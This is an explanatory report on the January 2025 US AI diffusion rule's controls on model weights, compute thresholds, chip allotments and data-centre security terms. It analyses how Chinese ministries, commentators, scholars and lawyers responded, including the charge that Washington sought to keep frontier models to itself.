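# Chinese readings of the AI diffusion rule's controls on model weights and compute thresholds

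## What the January 2025 rule said about model weights, compute and data centres

The AI diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US export regulation that the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. It was written by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule required exporters, for the first time, to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, meaning the numbers that make a trained model work. It also capped the AI computing power that most countries could buy and set security terms that foreign data centres had to meet to get more. Chinese officials, state researchers, scholars, lawyers and engineers soon began to comment on the rule. Their main charge was that it used the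 language of safety to hide an attempt to keep frontier models in American hands. The strength of that charge depends a good deal on the details of the rule.

BIS controls exports by listing an item, naming the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence, and announcing how it will treat applications. It normally approves applications under a "presumption of approval" unless it finds a problem, and normally refuses them under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. From October 2022 BIS used this system to keep advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to other countries of concern. The January 2025 rule covered every destination. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies this scope on the grounds that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled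 countries to buy restricted chips, and that model weights are even easier to pass along.

### Why BIS wanted to control weights

An AI model turns an input into an output through a very long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers design the structure of those steps and write it in code, but the program produces nonsense until it is trained. During training, the developer feeds it large amounts of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve the outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, which Chinese official statements call "model parameters". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. The architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so BIS treated the weights as the part worth guarding.

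BIS based its account of the dangers largely on two assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had judged that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had concluded that AI might lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for states and other groups. BIS added that, for example, a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give protocols and troubleshooting advice to people who lack the training to make a weapon unaided.

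Much of this could in principle happen through an ordinary chatbot. But developers build in safeguards that make a chatbot refuse certain requests, and a person who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. Weights can also be copied like any other file. BIS argued that a single diversion could be impossible to reverse and could, for example, give a terrorist organisation permanent access to everything the model can do. It also argued that if the weights of each new generation spread in stages, governments and developers would have time to study the risks and prepare defences before the rest of the world held copies. BIS named American technological leadership as a national security interest in its own right.

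BIS based its case for controlling model weights on a forecast by government experts. It accepted that controls on models below its threshold would be pointless, because those models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones. But it wrote that those models had shown "concerning capabilities", and that technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation would significantly reduce the barriers to dangerous activities.

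BIS wrote the rule for the next generation of models and defined that generation by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Published research shows that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the compute, and BIS found a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers of advanced models also fix a compute budget before they start, so they know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. The condition about a fixed architecture matters because a developer who finds a more efficient design gets a more capable model from the same compute.

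### The control on weights, step by step

The rule added a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of restricted items. The entry covered the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

The rule counts the mathematical operations that a developer performs in training. The count includes the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, but not collecting and selecting data. BIS showed the arithmetic for the simplest case, a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs, with N = I × O weights. Passing one item of data forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes another 4N, for a total of 6N per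 item and 6ND for a training set of D items. By that formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are words or pieces of words.

BIS anticipated that developers might try to stay under the threshold by using a large model to write the training data for a smaller one. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a company owns a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses it to write most of the data for a new model, which itself needs only 2 × 10^25. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but the new model counts as at least 1.1 × 10^26 and needs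 a licence. Developers counted each operation only once, even if an earlier model had supplied data to two intermediate models.

The broader of the entry's two exemptions covered open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Export law does not control published material, and BIS also cited the benefits of open weights, which small research groups use to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and which small companies use to build products such as translation tools. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". People who modified an open model and kept the result private also stayed exempt, up to a limit on extra training. That limit was 2 × 10^25 operations in BIS's explanatory text but 2.5 × 10^25 in the binding control entry. A larger allowance applied once open models had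 advanced far enough.

The other exemption concerned closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal such a model. It left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks. The working threshold was thus the higher of two numbers:

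threshold = max(10^26, operations needed to match the best open-weight model)

If somebody published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models below 3 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. BIS added that improvements in algorithms should not lower this exemption threshold, so that exporters could rely on an earlier classification of a model as exempt. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling.

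Both numbers count the operations used in training. 4E091 contains no test of whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, although BIS had described those dangers. The entry would not have covered an unusually efficient closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it was. It would have covered a harmless closed model trained with twice that number, unless open models had reached the same amount of training compute.

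Exporters needed a licence to send weights covered by the entry to any destination. BIS would presume denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from those places could receive weights without applying for a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. They could hold the weights at home or in any other country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. They had to keep the weights in a facility that met three sections of the security terms for data centres.

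The nationality of the company therefore mattered more than location. An American developer could keep its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company there needed a licence and could expect a refusal, as could the Canadian subsidiary of an Indian group. The nationality of employees mattered less. US export law normally treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but BIS waived this for permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the 18 partners. The waiver did not list any excluded nationalities.

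BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to things made abroad with controlled American technology, in this case weights trained on controlled chips. Chinese officials call this kind of reach "long-arm jurisdiction". Suppose a Chinese company rented a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, trained a closed model there that met the 4E091 definition, and then wanted to copy the weights to Shanghai. It would have needed an American licence, even if it had later fine-tuned the model on other chips, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Closed weights trained abroad entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction were not controlled.

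The rule gave cloud companies a warning rather than a new prohibition. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances in which an exporter should suspect that a deal will lead to a violation, and it added a twenty-eighth. The flag applies when a company rents out computing power to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, is outside the favoured list. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the weights. If the customer does, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that doesn't ask risks liability for aiding a violation. BIS was particularly concerned that the US subsidiary of a foreign group could train a model in the United States and then send the weights to its parent.

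The rule restricted who could hold model weights, but it did not control the use of models over the internet. People and companies anywhere could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and BIS stated that it imposed "no new restrictions" on either. Access still depended on the developer's terms and on other laws, but any claim that the January 2025 rule itself cut foreigners off from using American models is wrong.

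### Chips, country tiers and allotments

The second half of the rule covered the chips needed to train such models. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The new worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance was high relative to their area.

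How BIS treated a buyer depended on one of three groups of countries, which commentators came to call tiers.

The 18 partners faced little change. Their companies could buy chips without a licence once they certified, among other things, that they would not rent the chips to companies from elsewhere for training 4E091 models.

Arms-embargoed countries, with China the most important of them, stayed under the presumption of denial that already applied. Macau had the same treatment.

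The other countries, some 120 including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland, came under limits for the first time. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, though with some paperwork. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse licences beyond it. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised to up to double.

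Data centre operators could avoid the cap if BIS approved them in advance as "validated end users". Companies from the United States and the partner countries could seek a universal approval, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release for the rule, these companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from the middle group could seek a national approval for each country. Each approved company then had its own allotment in each country, separate from the national cap, and the allotment grew every quarter until 2027.

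The first allotment was 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. At 15,825 TPP per H100, the whole schedule converts to round numbers of chips, which suggests that officials counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.

A cluster of 40,000 H100s would need about 73 days to perform 10^26 operations. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed, that a training run achieves 40 per cent of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and that the whole cluster works on one model without a break. The cluster then performs 40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.6 × 10^19, operations a second and reaches 10^26 in some 6.3 million seconds. At 30 per cent of full speed the run would take 98 days, and at 50 per cent it would take 59. With 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, the 73 days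 would fall to about 37.

The table applies the same assumptions to every quarter. Only the TPP figures come from BIS. The numbers of days for the later, larger clusters are probably too low, since efficiency tends to fall as clusters grow.

| Period | Allotment per company per country (million TPP) | H100 equivalent | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 73 |
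| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 49 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 37 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 24 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 17 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 13 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 11 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 |

So even the smallest allotment gave an approved company enough hardware to cross the threshold in about ten weeks. BIS had sized the allotments to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, and the training compute for those models was moving well past 10^26 operations. Only a separate condition on chip use kept an approved Indian or Brazilian operator from training a model of that size.

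### The security terms for approved data centres

That condition was one of 19 numbered paragraphs in a supplement to the rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An operator had to accept these terms to gain approval and could lose its status, nationally or worldwide, if it broke them. The main terms were as follows.

- **Training.** The operator could not train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the partner countries, or rent out computing power for such training to a company from elsewhere, unless BIS agreed. It could fine-tune an existing one with up to a quarter of the original training operations. It could also offer API access and rent out chips for running models, and BIS undertook to prohibit these only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.
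- **Storing weights.** Controlled weights could sit only in the favoured countries, or in facilities elsewhere, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, that companies from the favoured countries owned or operated. The machines that held them could not serve other organisations.
- **Limits on data flow.** The operator had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, decide how much data it needed to send out, and enforce that rate. If the rate would allow somebody to extract the weights within six months, access had to run through a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that point comes at about 127 kilobytes a second.
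- **Buildings and computer security.** The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server core could have no windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock roving patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- **Ownership and partners.** The operator had to be free of ties to military and military-intelligence end users, a term of US export law, and joint research counted as a tie. It had to be free of ownership, control or influence linked to an embargoed country. It had to report joint ventures with companies from those countries and almost any investment by them; the exception for listed companies stopped at 1 per cent or one million dollars, whichever was lower.
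- **Suppliers.** The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries. It also had to follow American rules on outbound investment, even if it was not American.
- **Staff.** People who had worked for the government, the military or an intelligence service of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access. People who had worked for companies there needed extra vetting.
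- **Uses.** Operators had to prevent use by the militaries and intelligence services of embargoed countries, and use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data.
- **Inspection.** The operator had to account for its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and open them to BIS, on site if BIS asked. Operators with national approval also had to report their customers and show that they could prove the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

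National approval further required an arrangement between the host government and Washington, and if either side withdrew, BIS could revoke the operator's status.

Some of these terms directly serve the purpose BIS gave for the weight control. Dedicated machines, limits on data flow and vetted staff all help prevent theft of the weights. The supplier and investment terms go further, because they required an operator in a third country to change its commercial relations with Chinese companies whether or not it held any controlled weights. Security concerns can explain these terms too, since an intruder could gain access through equipment or shareholders, but they also imposed a commercial cost on Chinese suppliers that American suppliers did not face.

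The supplement ended with an exemption for the intentional publication of weights, data or code. If an approved operator in the middle group trained a model above 10^26 operations and released the weights to everyone, 4E091 would not have covered them, but the operator would have needed permission from BIS to train the same model and keep it private.

### The life of the rule

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register on 15 January. Most obligations were to begin on 15 May 2025, and the strictest data centre requirements on 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and officials were told not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text was still in the regulations in mid-2026, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) pointed out. A new interim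 final rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, including the control on model weights. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists the new rule as a reversal of the AI diffusion rule.

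## The first Chinese responses, January 2025

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded to the rule on 13 January 2025, the night it came out. MOFCOM speaks for the government on trade and runs China's own export controls, so its statement carries more authority on this subject than anything else published in China that week. The Foreign Ministry responded on 14 January. Over the next few days, state newspapers, business magazines and trade websites published the views of researchers and executives, most of whom talked about chips.

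### The Ministry of Commerce on 13 January

Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025) contains a nearly complete English version of the statement. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

MOFCOM's spokesperson began by saying that the rule tightened controls on "AI chips, model parameters, and other related items", expanded long-arm jurisdiction, and created obstacles for third parties trading normally with China. The ministry had thus noticed the new control on weights within hours, but the spokesperson did not mention the threshold of 10^26 operations, the exemption for open-weight models, or the reasons BIS had given for guarding weights.

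The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction had a basis in the foreign direct product rule, which reached Chinese models trained abroad on American chips. *China Rebukes Biden Administration for New AI Export Controls*, an English-language article from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, explained the term as "an arbitrary judicial practice". That is misleading in this case, because BIS applies its controls abroad through licences rather than courts.

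The complaint about third parties is also consistent with the rule's supplier and investment terms for approved data centres. The spokesperson did not cite those terms, so it is unclear whether MOFCOM had them in mind or was making a more general complaint.

The spokesperson then said that American companies had complained through various channels that the government was rushing the rule out without enough discussion and that the rule regulated AI excessively. The Biden administration, the spokesperson said, "turned a deaf ear". This account is largely accurate. An Oracle executive attacked the plan on 5 January, and the US chip industry's main association did so on 6 January. BIS still went ahead with an interim final rule, which lets an agency act before taking public comments.

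MOFCOM next charged that Washington had "generalized" the concept of national security, a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for putting a security label on ordinary commerce. This was as close as MOFCOM came to addressing the safety rationale. The charge is stronger against BIS's treatment of American technological leadership as a security interest in itself, which is a broad use of the term, than against its argument that model weights could help people build weapons of mass destruction. If that argument is true, it describes a security problem on any normal definition, and MOFCOM did not say whether it believed it.

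The spokesperson also called the rule a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules, without naming an agreement or article. The spokesperson ended the statement by listing harms to trade between countries, to innovation and to companies everywhere, including American ones, and by promising to take "necessary measures".

MOFCOM did not specify those measures. It made a second statement on 15 January, which Wang (2025), in *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions*, reported for the state newspaper China Daily. This time the spokesperson complained about a series of American actions, including restrictions on Chinese software in connected cars and an investigation of Chinese drones, and dismissed the "so-called national security concerns" behind them. Du and Liu (2025), in *China’s Response to the U.S. Expansion of Chip Restrictions*, covered the same days for the business magazine Caixin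 Weekly. They reported that MOFCOM also criticised US subsidies to chipmakers and threatened trade investigations. Shares in leading Chinese chip companies, they added, rose by more than 10 per cent during trading on 17 January, but none of these reactions concerned model weights.

### The Foreign Ministry on 14 January

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took a question about the rule from China News Service, a state news agency. The ministry published the official transcript as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). Guo first referred to the MOFCOM statement and repeated its points about national security and export controls in harsher language, accusing the United States of abusing the controls "to maliciously suppress China".

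Guo then made an argument that MOFCOM had not. Guo said that AI was "humanity's common asset" and should not become a game for rich countries and wealthy people, or open another gap in development. In Guo's account, the United States was splitting the world into tiers to keep its supremacy, with access for countries that were "close" and none for "the rest". Guo said the "real purpose" was to deny China and other developing countries the right to advance their science and develop on their own.

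That last sentence has a different meaning in another official translation. *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guo criticised the United States for "effectively depriving" developing countries of their rights. This wording describes an effect, which is much easier to establish than a purpose. Anyone can read the caps in the rule and argue about how far they would hold a country back, but a claim about purpose needs evidence of what American officials wanted.

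The remark about tiers described the rule fairly, and the 18 partners in the most favoured group were all rich. But "barring access" was true only of the embargoed countries, since the middle group could still buy chips up to the caps and use American models over the internet. The tiers also did not neatly separate rich countries from poor ones, since Switzerland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia faced caps too.

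The United States had already blocked most sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and 2023, so the worldwide caps were a new burden mainly for other countries. Speaking for "developing countries, including China" let Guo present China as one of many victims and appeal to governments in the middle group. Guo then listed Chinese diplomatic efforts: a Global Initiative for AI Governance, a group of friends for cooperation on building AI capacity, and a United Nations General Assembly resolution on the same subject. More than 140 countries had supported the resolution in July 2024, according to the Global Times article *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025).

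Guo did not mention model weights or the compute threshold, and did not say whether any AI model might be too dangerous to spread.

### What the commentators argued

The press then quoted a small group of commentators, who spoke with much less authority than the ministries. Some worked for state institutions, but none claimed to be giving the government's position.

Ma Jihua, whom Global Times described as a veteran observer of the telecom industry, was among the first to respond. Ma said Washington was gathering allies into a "small circle" to contain China. Ma argued that the rule would hurt American chipmakers even though the allies were exempt, because the companies depended on a world market that the rule would shrink. Ma also thought an attempt to limit China's AI "by setting caps" was unlikely to work, because Chinese telecom operators and some computing centres already used domestic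 chips almost entirely. Ma gave no figures for this, and the caps did not apply to China, which remained under a presumption of denial.

Wang and Zhang interviewed Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research body. Lü expected the restrictions to backfire on companies such as Nvidia because the Chinese market was so big. That argument fits the controls of 2022 and 2023 better than the new rule, which mostly threatened Nvidia's sales outside China. Lü accepted that China might slow down in some areas but said it would eventually catch up or take the lead, possibly through a different approach.

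Hu Ming, deputy general manager of CCCC (Zhongwei) Big Data Technology, called the rule a "futile attempt" in the same article. Hu conceded a temporary slowdown but expected it to strengthen China's determination to make its own high-performance chips. Hu argued that China had an advantage in the vast range of practical settings where companies could train and improve AI. A chip company executive from Guangdong, who gave only the surname Zhou, agreed that China needed chips it could develop and control itself.

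*Experts pan latest US export controls*, a China Daily article (Fan, 2025), quoted two more experts. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, MOFCOM's research institute, warned of "uncontrollable risks to the global AI industry", by which he meant economic risks, because the two countries leading the field were being pushed apart. Zhou also predicted that the United States would slow its own progress. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, said that the controls would make Chinese companies spend more on research and achieve breakthroughs.

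Xiang appeared again in Wang's article of 17 January, alongside Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University. Zhu explained the timing by saying that the outgoing administration wanted to leave behind an anti-China policy that both American parties would support, so that Donald Trump would keep it.

These commentators claimed that the United States was seriously harming China's development, but also that China had its own chips and would hardly notice. Lü and Hu partly reconciled these claims by distinguishing short-term harm from long-term benefit. Ma said that many Chinese users had already stopped depending on American chips, which implied little harm even in the short term.

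Judging by the affiliations the newspapers gave, the seven people worked in telecoms, chips, data services, trade research and international relations. None specialized in AI safety or worked for a company known for developing large AI models. This probably helps explain why they said so much about chips.

### Arguments borrowed from American industry

Two official responses and eleven press articles from 13 to 17 January give a fair picture of the first week. This count excludes reports that only relayed the two ministries' statements. At least twelve of the thirteen texts cited criticism from American companies or trade associations.

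Some responses consisted mostly of American criticism of the rule. Global Times' *US chip giant Nvidia criticizes new US rule* (2025) consists mainly of Nvidia's statement, a blog post by Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck, and Ma's remarks from the day before. Xinhua's *Tech industry slams Biden's new AI chip rules* (2025) quotes Nvidia, Oracle, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, but no Chinese speakers. Fan and Wang each also quoted the Semiconductor Industry Association, and Du and Liu opened their Caixin Weekly article with Oracle's estimate that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 per cent.

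On 20 January, as the Biden administration left office, China Daily published *US' AI export curbs dubbed unworkable* (Zhu, 2025), which quoted three people, all of them American. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said the framework would not hold China back because China would find substitutes. But he also wanted the United States to win the largest possible market share for its own companies and called it worthwhile "to seek to dominate the market". This view is strange to find in a Chinese state newspaper a week after Guo had accused Washington of clinging to its supremacy.

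Complaints from Nvidia and Oracle were attractive sources because they showed foreign readers that opposition to the rule extended beyond China, and because the companies knew their own business. The companies also had a great deal of money at stake, which the Chinese articles seldom gave as a reason for caution. Nvidia's share price fell by more than 10 per cent within a week, according to Du and Liu.

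The American criticism supports MOFCOM on the haste of the process and the damage to American business, but it does not support Guo's claim about the "real purpose". Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for American security, "while cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure". Glueck feared that it would hand most of the global AI chip market to "our Chinese competitors". Both wanted the United States to stay ahead and thought the rule was a bad way to do it.

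The borrowing also affected which parts of the rule Chinese readers heard about. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule as restrictions on exports of advanced integrated circuits, which the association's members sell. Nvidia also sells chips, and Oracle rents out computing power. None of the three had much reason to discuss the security of model weights, and articles built from their statements did not discuss it either.

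### Weights, the threshold and the safety rationale

Four of the thirteen texts explained the control on model weights and how the rule uses training compute to define it. TMTPost gave the threshold as 10^26 operations and added that the rule could cover weights produced abroad on American chips. Caixin published two explanatory articles on 15 January, Du's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) and *How New U.S. AI Export Controls Will Work* (2025), which also covered the exemption for open models.

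The fourth was *New Rules Of American AI Export Control* (2025), from the Chinese chip industry news site ijiwei. It identified the new control category, 4E091, and the warning to cloud companies about foreign customers. It also concluded that Chinese companies training large models overseas now faced a direct compliance risk, which neither ministry had mentioned.

Another four texts mentioned "model parameters" without explaining them: the MOFCOM statement, the Global Times and China Daily articles that quoted it, and a China Daily editorial. The remaining five did not mention weights. Guo's answer dealt with AI in general terms, and the other four were press articles about chips, markets and trade restrictions.

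The security rationale received even less attention. TMTPost quoted the White House's aim of making it hard for adversaries to "abuse advanced AI". Du reported BIS's argument that sending advanced models abroad, even to an ally, made China or another country of concern more likely to obtain them. Caixin's English article also presented the rule as a response to national security concerns. But neither of the two ministries nor any of the seven commentators addressed the specific dangers that BIS had described, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

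China Daily's editorial *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) contained the fullest Chinese discussion of risk that week. It called AI a "double-edged sword" that could threaten peace and stability, and recalled that Chinese and American officials had discussed the technology's risks in Geneva in May 2024. It argued that the new restrictions pushed AI in the opposite direction from the one agreed in Geneva, and that the United States was fencing off the technology to serve only itself. It also argued that the United Nations should take the main role in governing AI, but did not discuss whether stolen weights could do the damage that BIS feared, or how a UN framework would prevent it.

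The ministries therefore accused Washington of stretching the idea of security but did not answer its most specific security argument. This omission is a gap in their public case but weak evidence of what Chinese officials believed. MOFCOM replied within hours to a very long rule, and a spokesperson has little reason to repeat an opponent's best argument.

Chinese institutions later studied the weight control in detail. On 19 May 2025 CCID Think Tank, a government think tank, issued *人工智能扩散框架* ("AI diffusion framework", 2025), a Chinese translation of the rule's main contents, including 4E091, which it hoped would help the relevant departments. Prominent Chinese figures also discussed AI safety. In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, answered questions about why China had no AI safety institute. Fu said China had set up a research network on AI development and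 safety with government support, so that many institutions could take part, according to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), an account from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

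## The argument that Washington wanted to keep frontier models to itself, early 2025

Chinese critics usually made the charge that the AI diffusion rule served an American monopoly in a single sentence, like Guo Jiakun's remark about its "real purpose", but the full argument has several premises. The rule let few companies outside the United States and its 18 partners hold the weights of the most powerful closed models. It also kept most other countries' computing power below the level needed to train the next frontier models. Such a country could neither receive a frontier model nor build one, so it had to pay for access to someone else's, and in early 2025 the seller was usually American. The last premise is that Washington talked about safety because other governments would accept that as a reason, but not American advantage.

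Anyone can check the premises about weights and computing power against the rule, but the premise about motive is harder to test because the same restriction can serve both safety and advantage.

The claim that Washington wanted to keep frontier models to itself can mean three things. Washington may have wanted a monopoly for American companies, which would shut out France and Japan. It may have wanted a lasting lead for an American-led group of countries, which would include them. Or it may have wanted only to keep frontier models from China, which could leave India and Brazil unrestricted, provided that they did not pass anything on.

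### The Chinese versions

Chinese writers who went beyond slogans mostly wrote about chips, and none of those discussed here combined all the premises into one argument about model weights. The idea that Washington wanted a monopoly on frontier models is therefore partly an inference from what they wrote about hardware. The inference is reasonable because BIS itself wrote that countries of concern could not train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

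Zhang and Li (2025) gave one of the fullest early versions of this argument in *排他性思路违背全球AI发展潮流* ("Exclusionary thinking goes against the trend of global AI development"), written for the Chinese edition of Global Times on 18 February. Zhang Xin is a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, where Li Xuran is a researcher. They argued that American policy aimed chiefly to dominate the global AI industry. In their account, export controls and investment screening kept technology from competitors abroad, while deregulation and projects such as Stargate, a plan to invest up to 500 billion dollars in AI infrastructure, helped American companies move faster at home.

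Zhang and Li placed the diffusion rule on the foreign track, alongside a companion rule that made chip foundries and packaging companies check their customers more closely. They were most specific about the approved status that data centre operators could seek, which they saw as a way to draw more companies into a camp that was blockading China. The rule's supplier and investment terms for approved operators give this reading some support.

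Zhang and Li described the rule as an attempt to reshape the world's chip supply and did not mention its control on model weights. They mentioned weights only when discussing an earlier executive order by President Biden that required companies to report who owned the weights of certain models. They also warned that Trump's repeal of that order could leave the United States without protection against catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control.

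This warning complicates the charge of pretext, because if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, officials who cited such dangers may have meant what they said. Biden's officials wrote both the safety order and the export rule, and Trump revoked the order. His decision to drop safety checks at home is therefore not evidence that Biden's officials were insincere about restricting exports for the sake of safety.

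The word "monopoly" appeared later, in an October 2025 article in the Pacific Journal by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai who studies cybersecurity and AI governance, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of the Chinese-American AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period"), they argued that the American goal had changed from staying ahead to "locking in the gap". They reasoned that a relative lead was enough as long as Chinese models were a generation behind, but that once Chinese models performed almost as well, Washington could keep its advantage only by putting up barriers around chips, algorithms, data and talent. They called one part of this policy a "compute monopoly" and also referred to a "weight blockade".

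Lu and Cai's evidence supports a narrower claim. To illustrate the compute monopoly, they described how the United States worked with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of mainland China. That is a group of suppliers denying goods to one country, which is different from American companies having the market to themselves. They also wrote, without citing a source, that the US Commerce Department had brought cloud computing, model weights and advanced algorithms under licensing in March 2025. That date does not match the January rule, which gave cloud companies only a warning.

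Lu and Cai treated at least some American talk of safety as sincere. In their account, the Biden administration paid close attention to AI safety while also using export controls to preserve American dominance, and the second Trump administration put competition first. They thought China and the United States still had considerable room to cooperate on AI safety and on stopping the spread of AI weapons.

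Caixin's journalists wrote earlier and dealt more directly with the effects of the caps. According to the automated summary on its website, Caixin's English explainer of 15 January described the quotas for countries such as Singapore and Vietnam as a way to restrict their ability to develop advanced models. According to a similar summary of their magazine article, Du and Liu wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could keep improving their models in the United States, where they had most of their AI computing power, while the caps held back competitors elsewhere. Foreign customers would then have to send their data to these companies for processing. American cloud companies could plausibly gain in this way, but that does not show that officials wrote the rule for that purpose. Du and Liu also expected the rule to hurt other American companies, especially chip sellers.

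Lawyers paid less attention to Washington's motives. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) called American export controls on AI a "geostrategic tool" in *AI 管制前沿* ("The frontier of AI controls"), a September client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They treated 4E091 and its threshold as a compliance matter, telling clients that BIS had planned to presume denial for companies with headquarters in China. A later note from the firm, Han Kun (2026), observed that BIS had extended its reach from chips to model training and finished models. Neither discussion of the rule accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly, but that is weak evidence of what the lawyers believed, since clients pay them to explain the rules.

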